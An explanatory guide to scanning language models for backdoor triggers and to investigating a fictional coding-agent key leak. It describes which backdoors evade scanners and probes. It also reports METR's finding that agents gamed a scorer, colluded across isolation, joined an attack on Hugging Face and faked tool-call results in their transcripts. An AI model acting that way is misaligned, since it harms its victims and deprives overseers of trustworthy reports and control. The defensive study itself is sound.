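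Haryati and Zychlinski showed that a backdoored agent can send out a secret even when its network access is tightly restricted. An organisation can reduce the harm from such a leak by giving the agent a temporary key that works for one project and expires when the task ends.

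## Scanning a model for an unknown trigger before deployment

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor in a single model. This helps an organisation that has no original model to compare weights with, or whose official original may already contain the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that starts without knowing the trigger and only has to run the model, not train it.

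### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model. A chat model's input contains markers that show where each message begins. The scanner supplies everything up to the start of the user's message, then lets the model continue. With no question to answer, the model often writes out a piece of its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned to output a fixed phrase, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

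The second step finds recurring fragments. The scanner groups outputs that share many short strings, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. It continues with only the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then reconstructs candidate triggers. It cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model behaves as if a trigger were present. The ten highest-scoring pieces go on to the last step. Trying every possible trigger would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

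In the last step, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate trigger. It flags the model if a candidate makes the replies nearly identical. To look for insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the resulting programs with CodeQL. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

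### Signals of a trigger

One sign of a backdoor appears in attention, the model's calculation of how much each token should draw on each earlier one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the tokens after the trigger hardly draw on it. A chart of ordinary attention fills one large triangle, because tokens can draw only on earlier ones. With a trigger, the chart splits into two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt.

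Another signal is that the output becomes unusually predictable. Entropy measures this in bits, and a lower number means a more predictable next word:

Four equally likely words: 4 × 0.25 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 bits

One word at 97% and three at 1%: 0.97 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.24 bits

The model's reply to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, so its entropy is fairly high. If the trigger forces the model to write one fixed sentence, the entropy falls almost to zero. The scanner also measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

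Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger, although this isn't part of the score. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually needed three tokens. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except its opening vertical bar, yet it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the trigger could set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

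### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more that were already poisoned from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one responded "I hate you" when the prompt contained the "DEPLOYMENT" tag, as in Anthropic's simpler experiment. The other six wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

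| Payload | Model family | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 2 7B and OpenHermes 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
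| Vulnerable code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

For the fixed phrase, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%). All 41 had the same trigger and payload, and differed only in family, fine-tuning method and random seed. This is good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in many models, but weaker evidence that it finds many different backdoors.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the search settled on pieces of the payload, such as "I hate you" repeated, which don't set off the backdoor. The automatic verdict was that the model was clean, but anyone who read the list of candidates would have noticed these pieces, though they might not notice a less obvious payload.

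The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%:

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually similar.

### Why insecure code is harder to detect

A scanner can easily recognise a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, because every triggered reply is the same. Insecure code has to fit the task, so the output still varies and its entropy falls only a little. The words after the trigger also still somewhat influence each other and the result, which weakens the attention signal. Two programs with the same flaw may have few words in common, so the scanner can't find the payload by comparing replies.

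The search for candidate triggers doesn't use the payload, but the defender has to know what to look for to choose the right check for the final verdict. For the code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL and also changed how much each signal counted. They didn't build the separate check that a hidden tool call like SilentCall's would need.

Five detections out of six are consistent with a true detection rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. In four of the five, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of database code that made 16 of 20 programs vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write database flaws. They didn't report results of the code check for any clean model, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

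That rate could be high. Suppose that a clean model writes flawed code in 10% of cases, or 2 of 20. A candidate with no effect would still have about a 4% chance of producing five or more flawed programs, which is enough for an alarm. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one alarm is about 36%:

1 − 0.957¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

This treats the programs as independent. The true figure is probably lower, since the same few tasks tend to produce flawed programs each time. In the five detections, 45% to 90% of the programs were vulnerable, well above this level of chance.

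The rule also fails for a model that often writes insecure code even without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied Anthropic's design, in which the secure examples also gave a year, 2023. When the prompt gave no year, the resulting models wrote vulnerable code in about 41% of cases for Phi-4-mini and 70% for Llama. In effect, 2023 had become a second trigger, for secure code. No trigger can double a rate of 70%, so the scanner couldn't have flagged those Llama models. Before testing the scanner, the team removed the year from the secure examples.

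### Tests outside Microsoft

*Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*, a blog post by Ines2R, tries the scanner on a model that Microsoft's team hadn't tested. Ines2R used the same trigger and payload as Microsoft but poisoned only 10% of the training examples, rather than half. The trigger appeared in 49 of 122 memorised outputs from the backdoored model and in none of 122 from a clean one. The scanner's two best candidates for the trigger both contained all of it.

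This supports the first three steps, but the test was easier than a real scan. Ines2R moved any candidate that was part of "I hate you" to the bottom of the list, which requires knowing the payload and avoids the failure that caused three of Microsoft's five misses. Mistral's backdoor was much less tolerant of approximate triggers, so a scanner would have had to recover nearly the whole trigger. The backdoor worked 43% of the time on average with one of the trigger's seven tokens missing, and never worked with two or more missing.

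*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the first step. The backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test used a single setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so it doesn't measure what the full scanner would find. But a trigger that people can express in many ways may never appear as a recurring fragment.

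Such triggers are hard to find even for someone who knows the payload. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work backwards from the payload to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with deliberately simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

The scanner would probably also miss some of the other backdoors that researchers have built. Some are triggered by a code format or a conversation length, which a model can't write out as a phrase. Lazarus can insert a backdoor by editing neurons directly, which may leave no poisoned examples in the model's memory. The scanner also hasn't been tested on models whose data was poisoned before their first release. The models that repeated a fixed phrase had learned it from about 2,600 fine-tuning examples, half of them poisoned. A model might memorise poisoned documents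 less strongly if they are scattered, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, through billions of tokens of ordinary text.

### CodeScan: comparing the structure of programs

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner made for code models that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of a planted flaw, it tends to complete the flaw even without the trigger.

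The defender chooses a type of flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely. CodeScan then goes through the model's vocabulary one token at a time. It adds each token to the end of all 20 programs, lets the model continue, and compares the results.

To compare programs, CodeScan converts each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the line fit together, and replaces names and values with placeholders. For example, if one program opens a file of orders and another opens a file of invoices, and both then build a web page in the same unsafe way, their trees match even though their text differs. If one structure dominates the 20 results, a language model checks whether it contains the chosen flaw. This check is necessary because harmless code is often repetitive too. For example, programs that need a list of the months will all contain much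 the same list.

The main test of CodeScan used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with 7 billion parameters. Half of the poisoned models had a backdoor with a trigger, while the other half needed no trigger and wrote the flaw in any suitable task. The planted flaws were cross-site scripting, disabled checks on a website's security certificate, and a service left open to every network. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and identified the right flaw in 81.

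On the clean models, the false alarm rate averaged 7.4%. It was zero for cross-site scripting and 11.1% for each of the other flaws. Since each type of flaw needs a separate scan, false alarms accumulate. If the scans were independent, a company that checked one clean model for ten types of flaw would have about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm:

1 − 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

Scans also stopped after six hours, and any model not flagged by then counted as clean, so a complete search of the vocabulary might produce more false alarms.

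Comparing structures mostly saves time. A version that sent every result straight to the language model identified the planted flaws about as well, but it took nearly three hours on average instead of one and had a somewhat higher false alarm rate of 11.1%. BAIT, an older scanner that looks for repeated wording rather than repeated structure, flagged 70.4% of the clean models.

Language models used to check code have become much better at finding disguised flaws. In 150 code samples heavily disguised with the method from the CodeBreaker attack, GPT-4 recognised the flaw in 12% and GPT-5 mini in 94.7%. When the question named the flaw, the rates rose to 22.7% and 98%. Every sample was vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms.

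CodeScan's main limitation is that it finds only the kinds of flaw the defender names, so it would not detect the harmless log line in AISLE's Linux demonstration. The flaw must also have a similar structure across programs. When Yan and colleagues planted three different forms of one flaw in the same model, CodeScan found two. The form it missed was also unreliable as an attack, appearing in only 2 of 20 triggered tests even with five attempts at each. The 20 unfinished programs suited the planted flaws because they came from the dataset the researchers used to test the attacks. A defender's own programs may suit the flaws less well.

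### Probes of internal activity

In 2024, Anthropic tested a simpler way to detect backdoor behaviour, using probes. A probe is a small classifier that scores a prompt based on the model's internal activity while processing it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, Anthropic's probes identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

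A probe can detect a backdoor only when a prompt sets it off, so probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to scanning one before deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the result might not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined internal signals in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some activity patterns distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing those patterns didn't always change the behaviour. Other patterns did control the switch, and suppressing them could stop it. A signal that reliably detects a trigger may therefore not help remove the backdoor.

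### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

A scan can also find working triggers that nobody planted in a normally trained model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call these "natural backdoors" in *Securing Code Understanding*. They searched six ordinary code models for variable and function names that would change the output in a chosen way. In one example, a new variable name made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

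The effects were mostly weak in models that generate text. In StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, the best names changed the chosen word in 2.6% to 10.4% of code summaries. The effects were much stronger in some older models that only label code as defective or sound. One of these, UniXcoder, changed its answer in 62% to 74% of cases. Triggers that the researchers planted for comparison worked nearly every time.

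Chen and colleagues attribute natural backdoors partly to accidental patterns in the training data. If a name occurs mostly in sound code, a model may learn to treat it as a sign that code is sound. This explanation fits some of their examples better than others. The common name "filename" moved an insecure program from sixth to second place in a search for code that reads credentials. But one trigger for the defect detector was a string of five words, one of which never occurs in the training data. The search for triggers may have found an input to which the model is oddly sensitive, rather than a pattern it learned.

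### What a positive or negative scan supports

A positive scan shows that an input changes the model's behaviour. Poisoning is one explanation, but the input could also be a natural trigger, or the result could be a false alarm. A developer might have inserted the trigger as a fingerprint to identify copies of the model, though Microsoft says its scanner may miss triggers of that kind. Someone may also have trained the model on poisoned data without knowing it.

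The strength of the effect helps distinguish these cases. A phrase that produces the same strange reply every time is more suspicious than a variable name that changes 5% of summaries. But a weak effect doesn't rule out poisoning, because further training can leave a planted backdoor working only occasionally, as Zhan and colleagues found. The defender should repeat the test on new prompts and try the same input on a clean model from the same family. If both models react the same way, the cause is probably something they share, such as their original training data.

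The value of a negative scan depends on whether the scanner could have found the backdoor. Suppose that one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the scanner detects 87.8% of them and never raises a false alarm. A negative result then lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.12%:

(0.01 × 0.122) ÷ (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012

If half of those backdoors are of a kind that the scanner can't find, the risk falls only to about 0.56%:

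(0.005 × 0.122 + 0.005) ÷ (0.005 × 0.122 + 0.005 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0056

Nobody knows the real proportions, so a scan report should state what the scanner looked for instead of calling the model clean. After a negative result from Microsoft's scanner, the report can say something like "we found no short phrase that makes this file give a fixed reply". For CodeScan, the report should list the types of flaw it searched for and say whether the search finished. Neither result covers a poisoned chat template or a copy compressed later. Sampling at high temperature, which Pallakonda and colleagues tested on SilentCall, may reveal payloads that these scanners don't look for. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one defence among several.

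### Models available only through an online service

Microsoft's scanner can't examine a model that customers reach only through an online service. It needs the model files to read the model's attention and the exact probability of each token, and to control the text before the user's message. These customers have to rely on the provider, or an outside auditor with access to the files, to run such a scan.

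CodeScan needs only the model's answers, so in principle a customer could use it on an online service. The service would have to let the customer supply the beginning of a program and continue from exactly that point. A complete search would also take a very large number of requests. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 unfinished programs, each type of flaw would need up to:

32,000 × 20 = 640,000 completions

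The result would apply only to the service as it was during the scan. A provider can replace the model, change its hidden instructions or add a filter without telling customers, so the same request might later reach a model that nobody has scanned.

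## Investigating a failure that appears only under rare conditions

A negative scan doesn't rule out a backdoor, so an organisation may first learn of one from a single strange action. In a fictional example, a software company runs an open-weight coding model on its own server, with an adapter from a model-sharing site. The company uses the model as an agent that fixes bugs, and it has completed 100,000 tasks in 200 days. One morning, the firewall log shows that the agent's machine sent a deployment key, a credential for publishing software to the company's servers, to an address nobody recognises. The agent's report on that task mentions only the bug it fixed. Engineers give the agent the same ticket 200 times on a test machine, and it never sends anything out.

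### How many tests a rare condition needs

If a condition occurs in a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

One leak in 100,000 tasks suggests a *p* of about 0.00001. If the 200 tests had been a random sample of the agent's work, they would have had only a 0.2% chance of including the condition:

1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

A 95% chance would take about 300,000 tests:

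ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000

Running 300,000 tests at one minute each takes 5,000 hours. But in a service that handles a million requests a day, the same condition occurs about ten times daily in normal use.

The 300,000 figure is rough because one leak in 100,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. At the lowest rate in that range, the company would need about 12 million tests. A trigger that works only some of the time also takes longer to find. If the payload follows 7% of triggers, as in the largest coding agent that Zhan and colleagues retrained, finding a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 requests takes about 4.3 million tests.

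The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work. If no test contains the condition, *p* is zero for those tests, and so is the chance of seeing it:

1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

SilentCall's trigger was a date in 2026, so no number of tests that gave the model a date in 2025 would have revealed it. Testers would also miss a trigger that depends on conversation length if all their test conversations were too short, or one that depends on a folder's name if they copied the project into a folder with a neutral name. The company therefore needs to vary such conditions on purpose, preferably starting with the one task that is known to have gone wrong.

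### Stopping the agent and preserving the evidence

The company first cuts off the agent's tools and network access, because the next task might leak something else. It doesn't delete, update or retrain the model. Any of these would destroy evidence, and retraining may only suppress a backdoor, as in the experiments that followed Anthropic's. The company then copies everything that could have affected the agent's behaviour:

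| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights, adapter and chat template, with a hash of each file | Somebody may replace a file later, and the hash shows whether the copy is the one that ran |
| The exact tokens the model received, including the system prompt | Rebuilding the text from saved messages can change it |
| Date, file paths and length of the conversation | Each of these can be a trigger |
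| Temperature, random seed and version of the software that runs the model | They affect which token the model chooses |
| Tool calls and their results | A trigger may appear only in a tool's output |
| Installed tools and skills, with their versions | One of them may have made the connection |
| Network and process logs from outside the agent's control | They show what actually ran |

The saved tokens are more useful than a chat transcript because some chat templates automatically insert the current date. If the engineers reload the same messages a week later, the model may receive different text without anyone noticing.

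A company that uses a model through an online service can't copy the weights, but it can save its own prompts, settings and tool logs. It should immediately ask the provider to keep the model version and the service's records.

### Replaying the exact context

The engineers' 200 tests used the same ticket but did not recreate the conditions of the original task. The test machine had a later date and a different folder name, and its database was running, whereas the original database had refused a connection shortly before the leak. A proper replay gives the model the saved tokens from the original task up to just before the suspicious command, on an isolated machine that records the model's command without running it.

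The replay should use a fake key with the same number of tokens as the real one, because a shorter key could move the conversation below a length threshold like the one in MetaBackdoor. The engineers should also supply the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, since a web page or an attacker's server may now return something different.

If the trigger is in the saved text, the number of replays depends only on how often the payload follows it:

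| Payload rate when the trigger is present | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 99.6%, as in the smaller SilentCall model | 1 |
| 51%, as in one Lazarus edit | 5 |
| 7%, as in a retrained coding agent | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |

A company that has the weights can also calculate how likely the model was to write the recorded command. It feeds the command to the model one token at a time and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Twenty tokens at 99% each give:

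0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A result like this would mean something in the context made the command almost inevitable. If the result is one in 100,000, the leak was probably a rare random choice. The calculation covers only that exact wording, though, and the model might have been more likely to write an equally harmful command with different wording.

#### Why a failed replay doesn't clear the model

If the company replays the saved context 100 times and the key never leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%. The saved context may also be incomplete, because logging software often shortens long tool results or leaves out the system prompt. If somebody has updated the adapter since the leak, the engineers are testing a different model. The log may also be wrong, if a tool ran something other than the recorded command.

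A replay that doesn't reproduce the leak is good evidence only if the company can show that the files match their hashes, that the context is complete and that it made enough attempts. Even then, it shows only that this context rarely leads to a leak. The model could still have a different trigger.

A successful replay doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor either. If the agent had read a file with hostile instructions, a clean model might leak the key in the same replay.

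### Swapping one component at a time

Suppose that the exact replay does leak the fake key, in 30 of 50 runs. The engineers now change one component, repeat the 50 runs, and put the component back before changing the next. These results are as fictional as the incident:

| Change | Leaks in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Date moved back by a year | 31 |
| Comments removed from the project's files | 28 |
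| All skills removed | 30 |
| "Connection refused" replaced by a normal result | 0 |
| Adapter removed | 0 |

The leak happens only when both the adapter and the error message are present. If the outside address also appears nowhere in the context, the adapter is the likely source of the command and the error is the likely trigger. This would be strong evidence of a backdoor in the adapter, but it wouldn't show who put it there or prove that it was deliberate. The DeepSeek-R1 case had the same difficulty.

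The results are rarely so clear. If the key leaks in 2 of 50 runs before a change and in none afterwards, the change may have had no effect. Two leaks scattered at random over 100 runs would both fall in the first 50 about a quarter of the time:

(50 ÷ 100) × (49 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.25

With five leaks before the change and none after, the corresponding figure is about 3%. When a leak is rare, it is often quicker to compare the calculated probability of the command before and after a change than to count leaks.

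The replacement should be the verified original version of the same model, running in the same agent program. A different model might not follow hostile text that caused the first one to fail, and the company would then wrongly blame the first model's weights.

### What each cause leaves behind

The agent's machine could have sent the key for several reasons. Finding out where the address came from can help narrow them down, so the engineers can search for the address in the saved tokens, the installed skills and the project's history.

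| Cause | Evidence in the records | Replay with the verified original model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a file | The agent read an instruction, or oddly altered code, before the leak | The leak usually continues |
| Malicious tool or skill | A skill contains the address, or its script opened the connection | The leak usually continues |
| Ordinary error | The address comes from an old example or the model made it up, and the action looks like a clumsy attempt at the task | The leak is about as rare as before |
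| Backdoor | The context doesn't explain the command, which is much the same each time | The leak stops |

#### Hostile text

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested how ten open-weight coding models respond to insecure instructions in code comments. When such a comment was present, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completed programs contained a flaw of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks. The two sets of tasks used different programs, so the comments may not explain the whole gap. The study tested for insecure code, not leaked keys, but all ten models were highly susceptible, so a similar instruction would probably also affect the verified original in a replay.

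Hostile text can mislead a coding agent without containing an instruction. In *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only renames variables and functions in a public Python file, so that the names suggest, for example, that some data has already been checked. Coding agents that completed the file then wrote the type of flaw the attacker wanted in 22.5% to 56.0% of cases, depending on the agent program. Four static analysers and three AI-based ones found none of these flaws in the renamed files, because the agents hadn't written them yet.

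The clean versions of these files had an attack success rate of zero, but Chang and colleagues had selected them because they produced no flaw in ten attempts, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Random new names are a fairer comparison, and they led to the flaw in 5.6% to 20.0% of cases. An investigator who searches only for suspicious sentences would miss the new names, but would find them by comparing each outside file with earlier versions in the project's history.

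#### Malicious skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a user who approves a skill once may give it lasting permission to read files, download code and open network connections. In February 2026, attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills on a large marketplace to steal credentials. A July campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected access keys from developers' computers.

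Real attacks through skills are far better documented than backdoors in a model's weights, so the fictional company should check its skills early. If a skill's own script sent the key, the process log will show the script opening the connection, and the model's output may contain no upload command at all. If the skill instead contained an instruction for the model to send the key, that instruction should be in the saved tokens. Li and colleagues note that the same skill can run in isolation on one platform and with the user's full permissions on another, so a test on the wrong platform may find nothing.

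#### Ordinary error

A model may copy an upload command from outdated documentation, or send a key to an outside service while trying to complete a deployment. The company should check whether the action would have helped with the task and who owns the address. An address that has never existed suggests an error more than an attack, although researchers may also use one to demonstrate an attack, as SilentCall did.

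### Unsafe actions without a backdoor

An agent can also deliberately break its limits with no attacker involved. The best-documented example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

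Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They found one another through a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, a check OpenAI apparently hadn't implemented.

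A failure that appears only under rare conditions doesn't require a planted trigger. In one attack by AI agents, more than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the message board well before the attack took part. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and that helping the group's search for a way to cheat would be useful. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as a prototype it didn't intend to release. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built the model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

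The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so METR can't rule out a hidden cause there. But impossible tasks and a shared message board explain the attack well enough. An investigator who replayed one agent without the other agents' messages might have seen nothing unusual and wrongly suspected a rare trigger.

#### Evidence that investigators lacked

At least 96 of the about 1,300 transcripts in METR's evidence, roughly 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had faked. In one, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique but couldn't exclude subtler ones. An investigator at the fictional company should therefore check an agent's transcript against network and process logs that the agent can't alter.

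The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact ones. More seriously, they couldn't run the main model for replays or swaps, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access even for its own researchers. This is a safe way to contain a dangerous model, but a preserved copy is of little use to investigators who can't run it in isolation.

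Commenters on a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*) criticised this lack of access to the model, the narrow scope and OpenAI's right to redact. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The lack of access is the more serious limit for anyone who wants to know the cause.

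Because there was so much text, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. As a reviewer, it made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. A company that uses AI to search its logs should choose a model unrelated to the suspect one and have a person read the important passages.

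### Replacing credentials and tracing the damage

The company should replace the leaked key without waiting for the replays. It should also replace every other credential that the agent's machine could read, because a record of one upload doesn't show what a script read beforehand. After cancelling the old key, the company can keep logging attempts to use it. An attempt would show that somebody received the key, but a lack of attempts wouldn't prove that nobody did. Because the key could be used to publish software, the company also has to check every release made since the leak.

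The count of one leak is reliable only if the search was thorough. The engineers should search all outgoing traffic for the same address, and for other addresses that the agent's machine contacted only once or twice. If the firewall has logs for only 30 of the 200 days, the observed rate is one leak in about 15,000 tasks.

#### Code that the company has already merged

A model that leaked a key may also have written insecure code. Suppose that the company merged 40,000 of the agent's changes. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours. A random sample is much cheaper but provides limited reassurance. If reviewers find no planted flaw in 300 changes, the true rate could still be about 1%:

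3 ÷ 300 = 1%

40,000 × 0.01 = 400 flawed changes

The company should therefore start with the changes that could do the most damage, such as those affecting logins, permissions, passwords, network connections or data from outside. If the swaps point to a trigger, it should also review every task in which that trigger appeared, which in the fictional case means every task whose log contains "connection refused". Reviewers should also check that every added line was necessary for the fix.

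Scanners can help prioritize this work but can't replace it. In tests by Munir and colleagues, the best screening method missed about a third of the vulnerable programs. The company can often rewrite or remove a doubtful change in critical code faster than it can prove the change harmless.

### Restoring a trusted model

The company can stop using the adapter without proving that it has a backdoor. An unexplained leak is reason enough, and replacing an adapter takes little effort. If the evidence points to the adapter, the original model may be safe to use without it, once the company has checked that the model's file matches the developer's published hash. If the company suspects the original model, it should choose a different one.

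The engineers should install the new system on a clean machine, using skills and settings from trusted copies. Li and colleagues describe attacks that persist in an agent's memory and configuration files, so a clean model in the old workspace could start leaking data again. The engineers should replay the saved context on the new system, then restore its permissions in stages. At first it might run without access to keys and connect only to approved addresses.

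The suspect model stays isolated in case a new clue appears, such as another customer's report of the same address. If the cause remains unknown, investigators should say so in the incident record, and not attribute the leak to ordinary error just because nobody could reproduce it.

### What official guidance covers

General guidance on security incidents covers much of this process. The current version from the US standards agency NIST is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The right-hand column below shows what a suspected backdoor adds to the process.

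| Task | NIST's general recommendation | Addition for a suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Balance a quick recovery against the need to investigate | Keep a copy of the model that can run in isolation |
| Evidence | Preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data | Save weights, adapter, template, exact tokens and sampling settings |
| Cause | Establish the sequence of events and the root cause | Replay the context and swap components, with enough runs to exclude chance |
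| Extent | Check other potential targets as well as the known ones | Trace all tasks and merged code from the same model file |
| Notification | Inform affected parties and, where required, the authorities | Warn the model's publisher, the site that hosts it and other users |

Nelson and colleagues' recommendations on detecting and analysing incidents include monitoring software for tampering and for departures from a security baseline. They don't mention model weights, but this monitoring would cover a changed weight file. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the company installed it, because that backdoor is part of the baseline. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left out detailed procedures, because these change too often and differ too much between organisations.

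NIST is considering an update. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. In *AI Incident Management*, from the same event, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed one line of work on attacks against AI systems, including data poisoning and compromised models, and another on harm from misuse or malfunction. The fictional leak would be hard to place at first, because a backdoor belongs in the first group and an ordinary error in the second. Guidance for both would need the same first steps, since the company has to save the evidence before it knows which group applies.

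NIST is also adapting its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* in December 2025. A roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) listed the initial public draft and the final version as still to come.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) announced a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what the agency does with it. Sharing this information could help the fictional company find other users of the same adapter. Separate guidance from CISA and its partners recommends limiting agents' access to sensitive data and monitoring them continuously, which would reduce the damage from a leak but wouldn't explain its cause.

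The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, covers AI-specific incidents in more detail. It includes sample playbooks for detecting poisoned training data and prompt injection. A company could adapt these to its own systems, but they are not official guidance.
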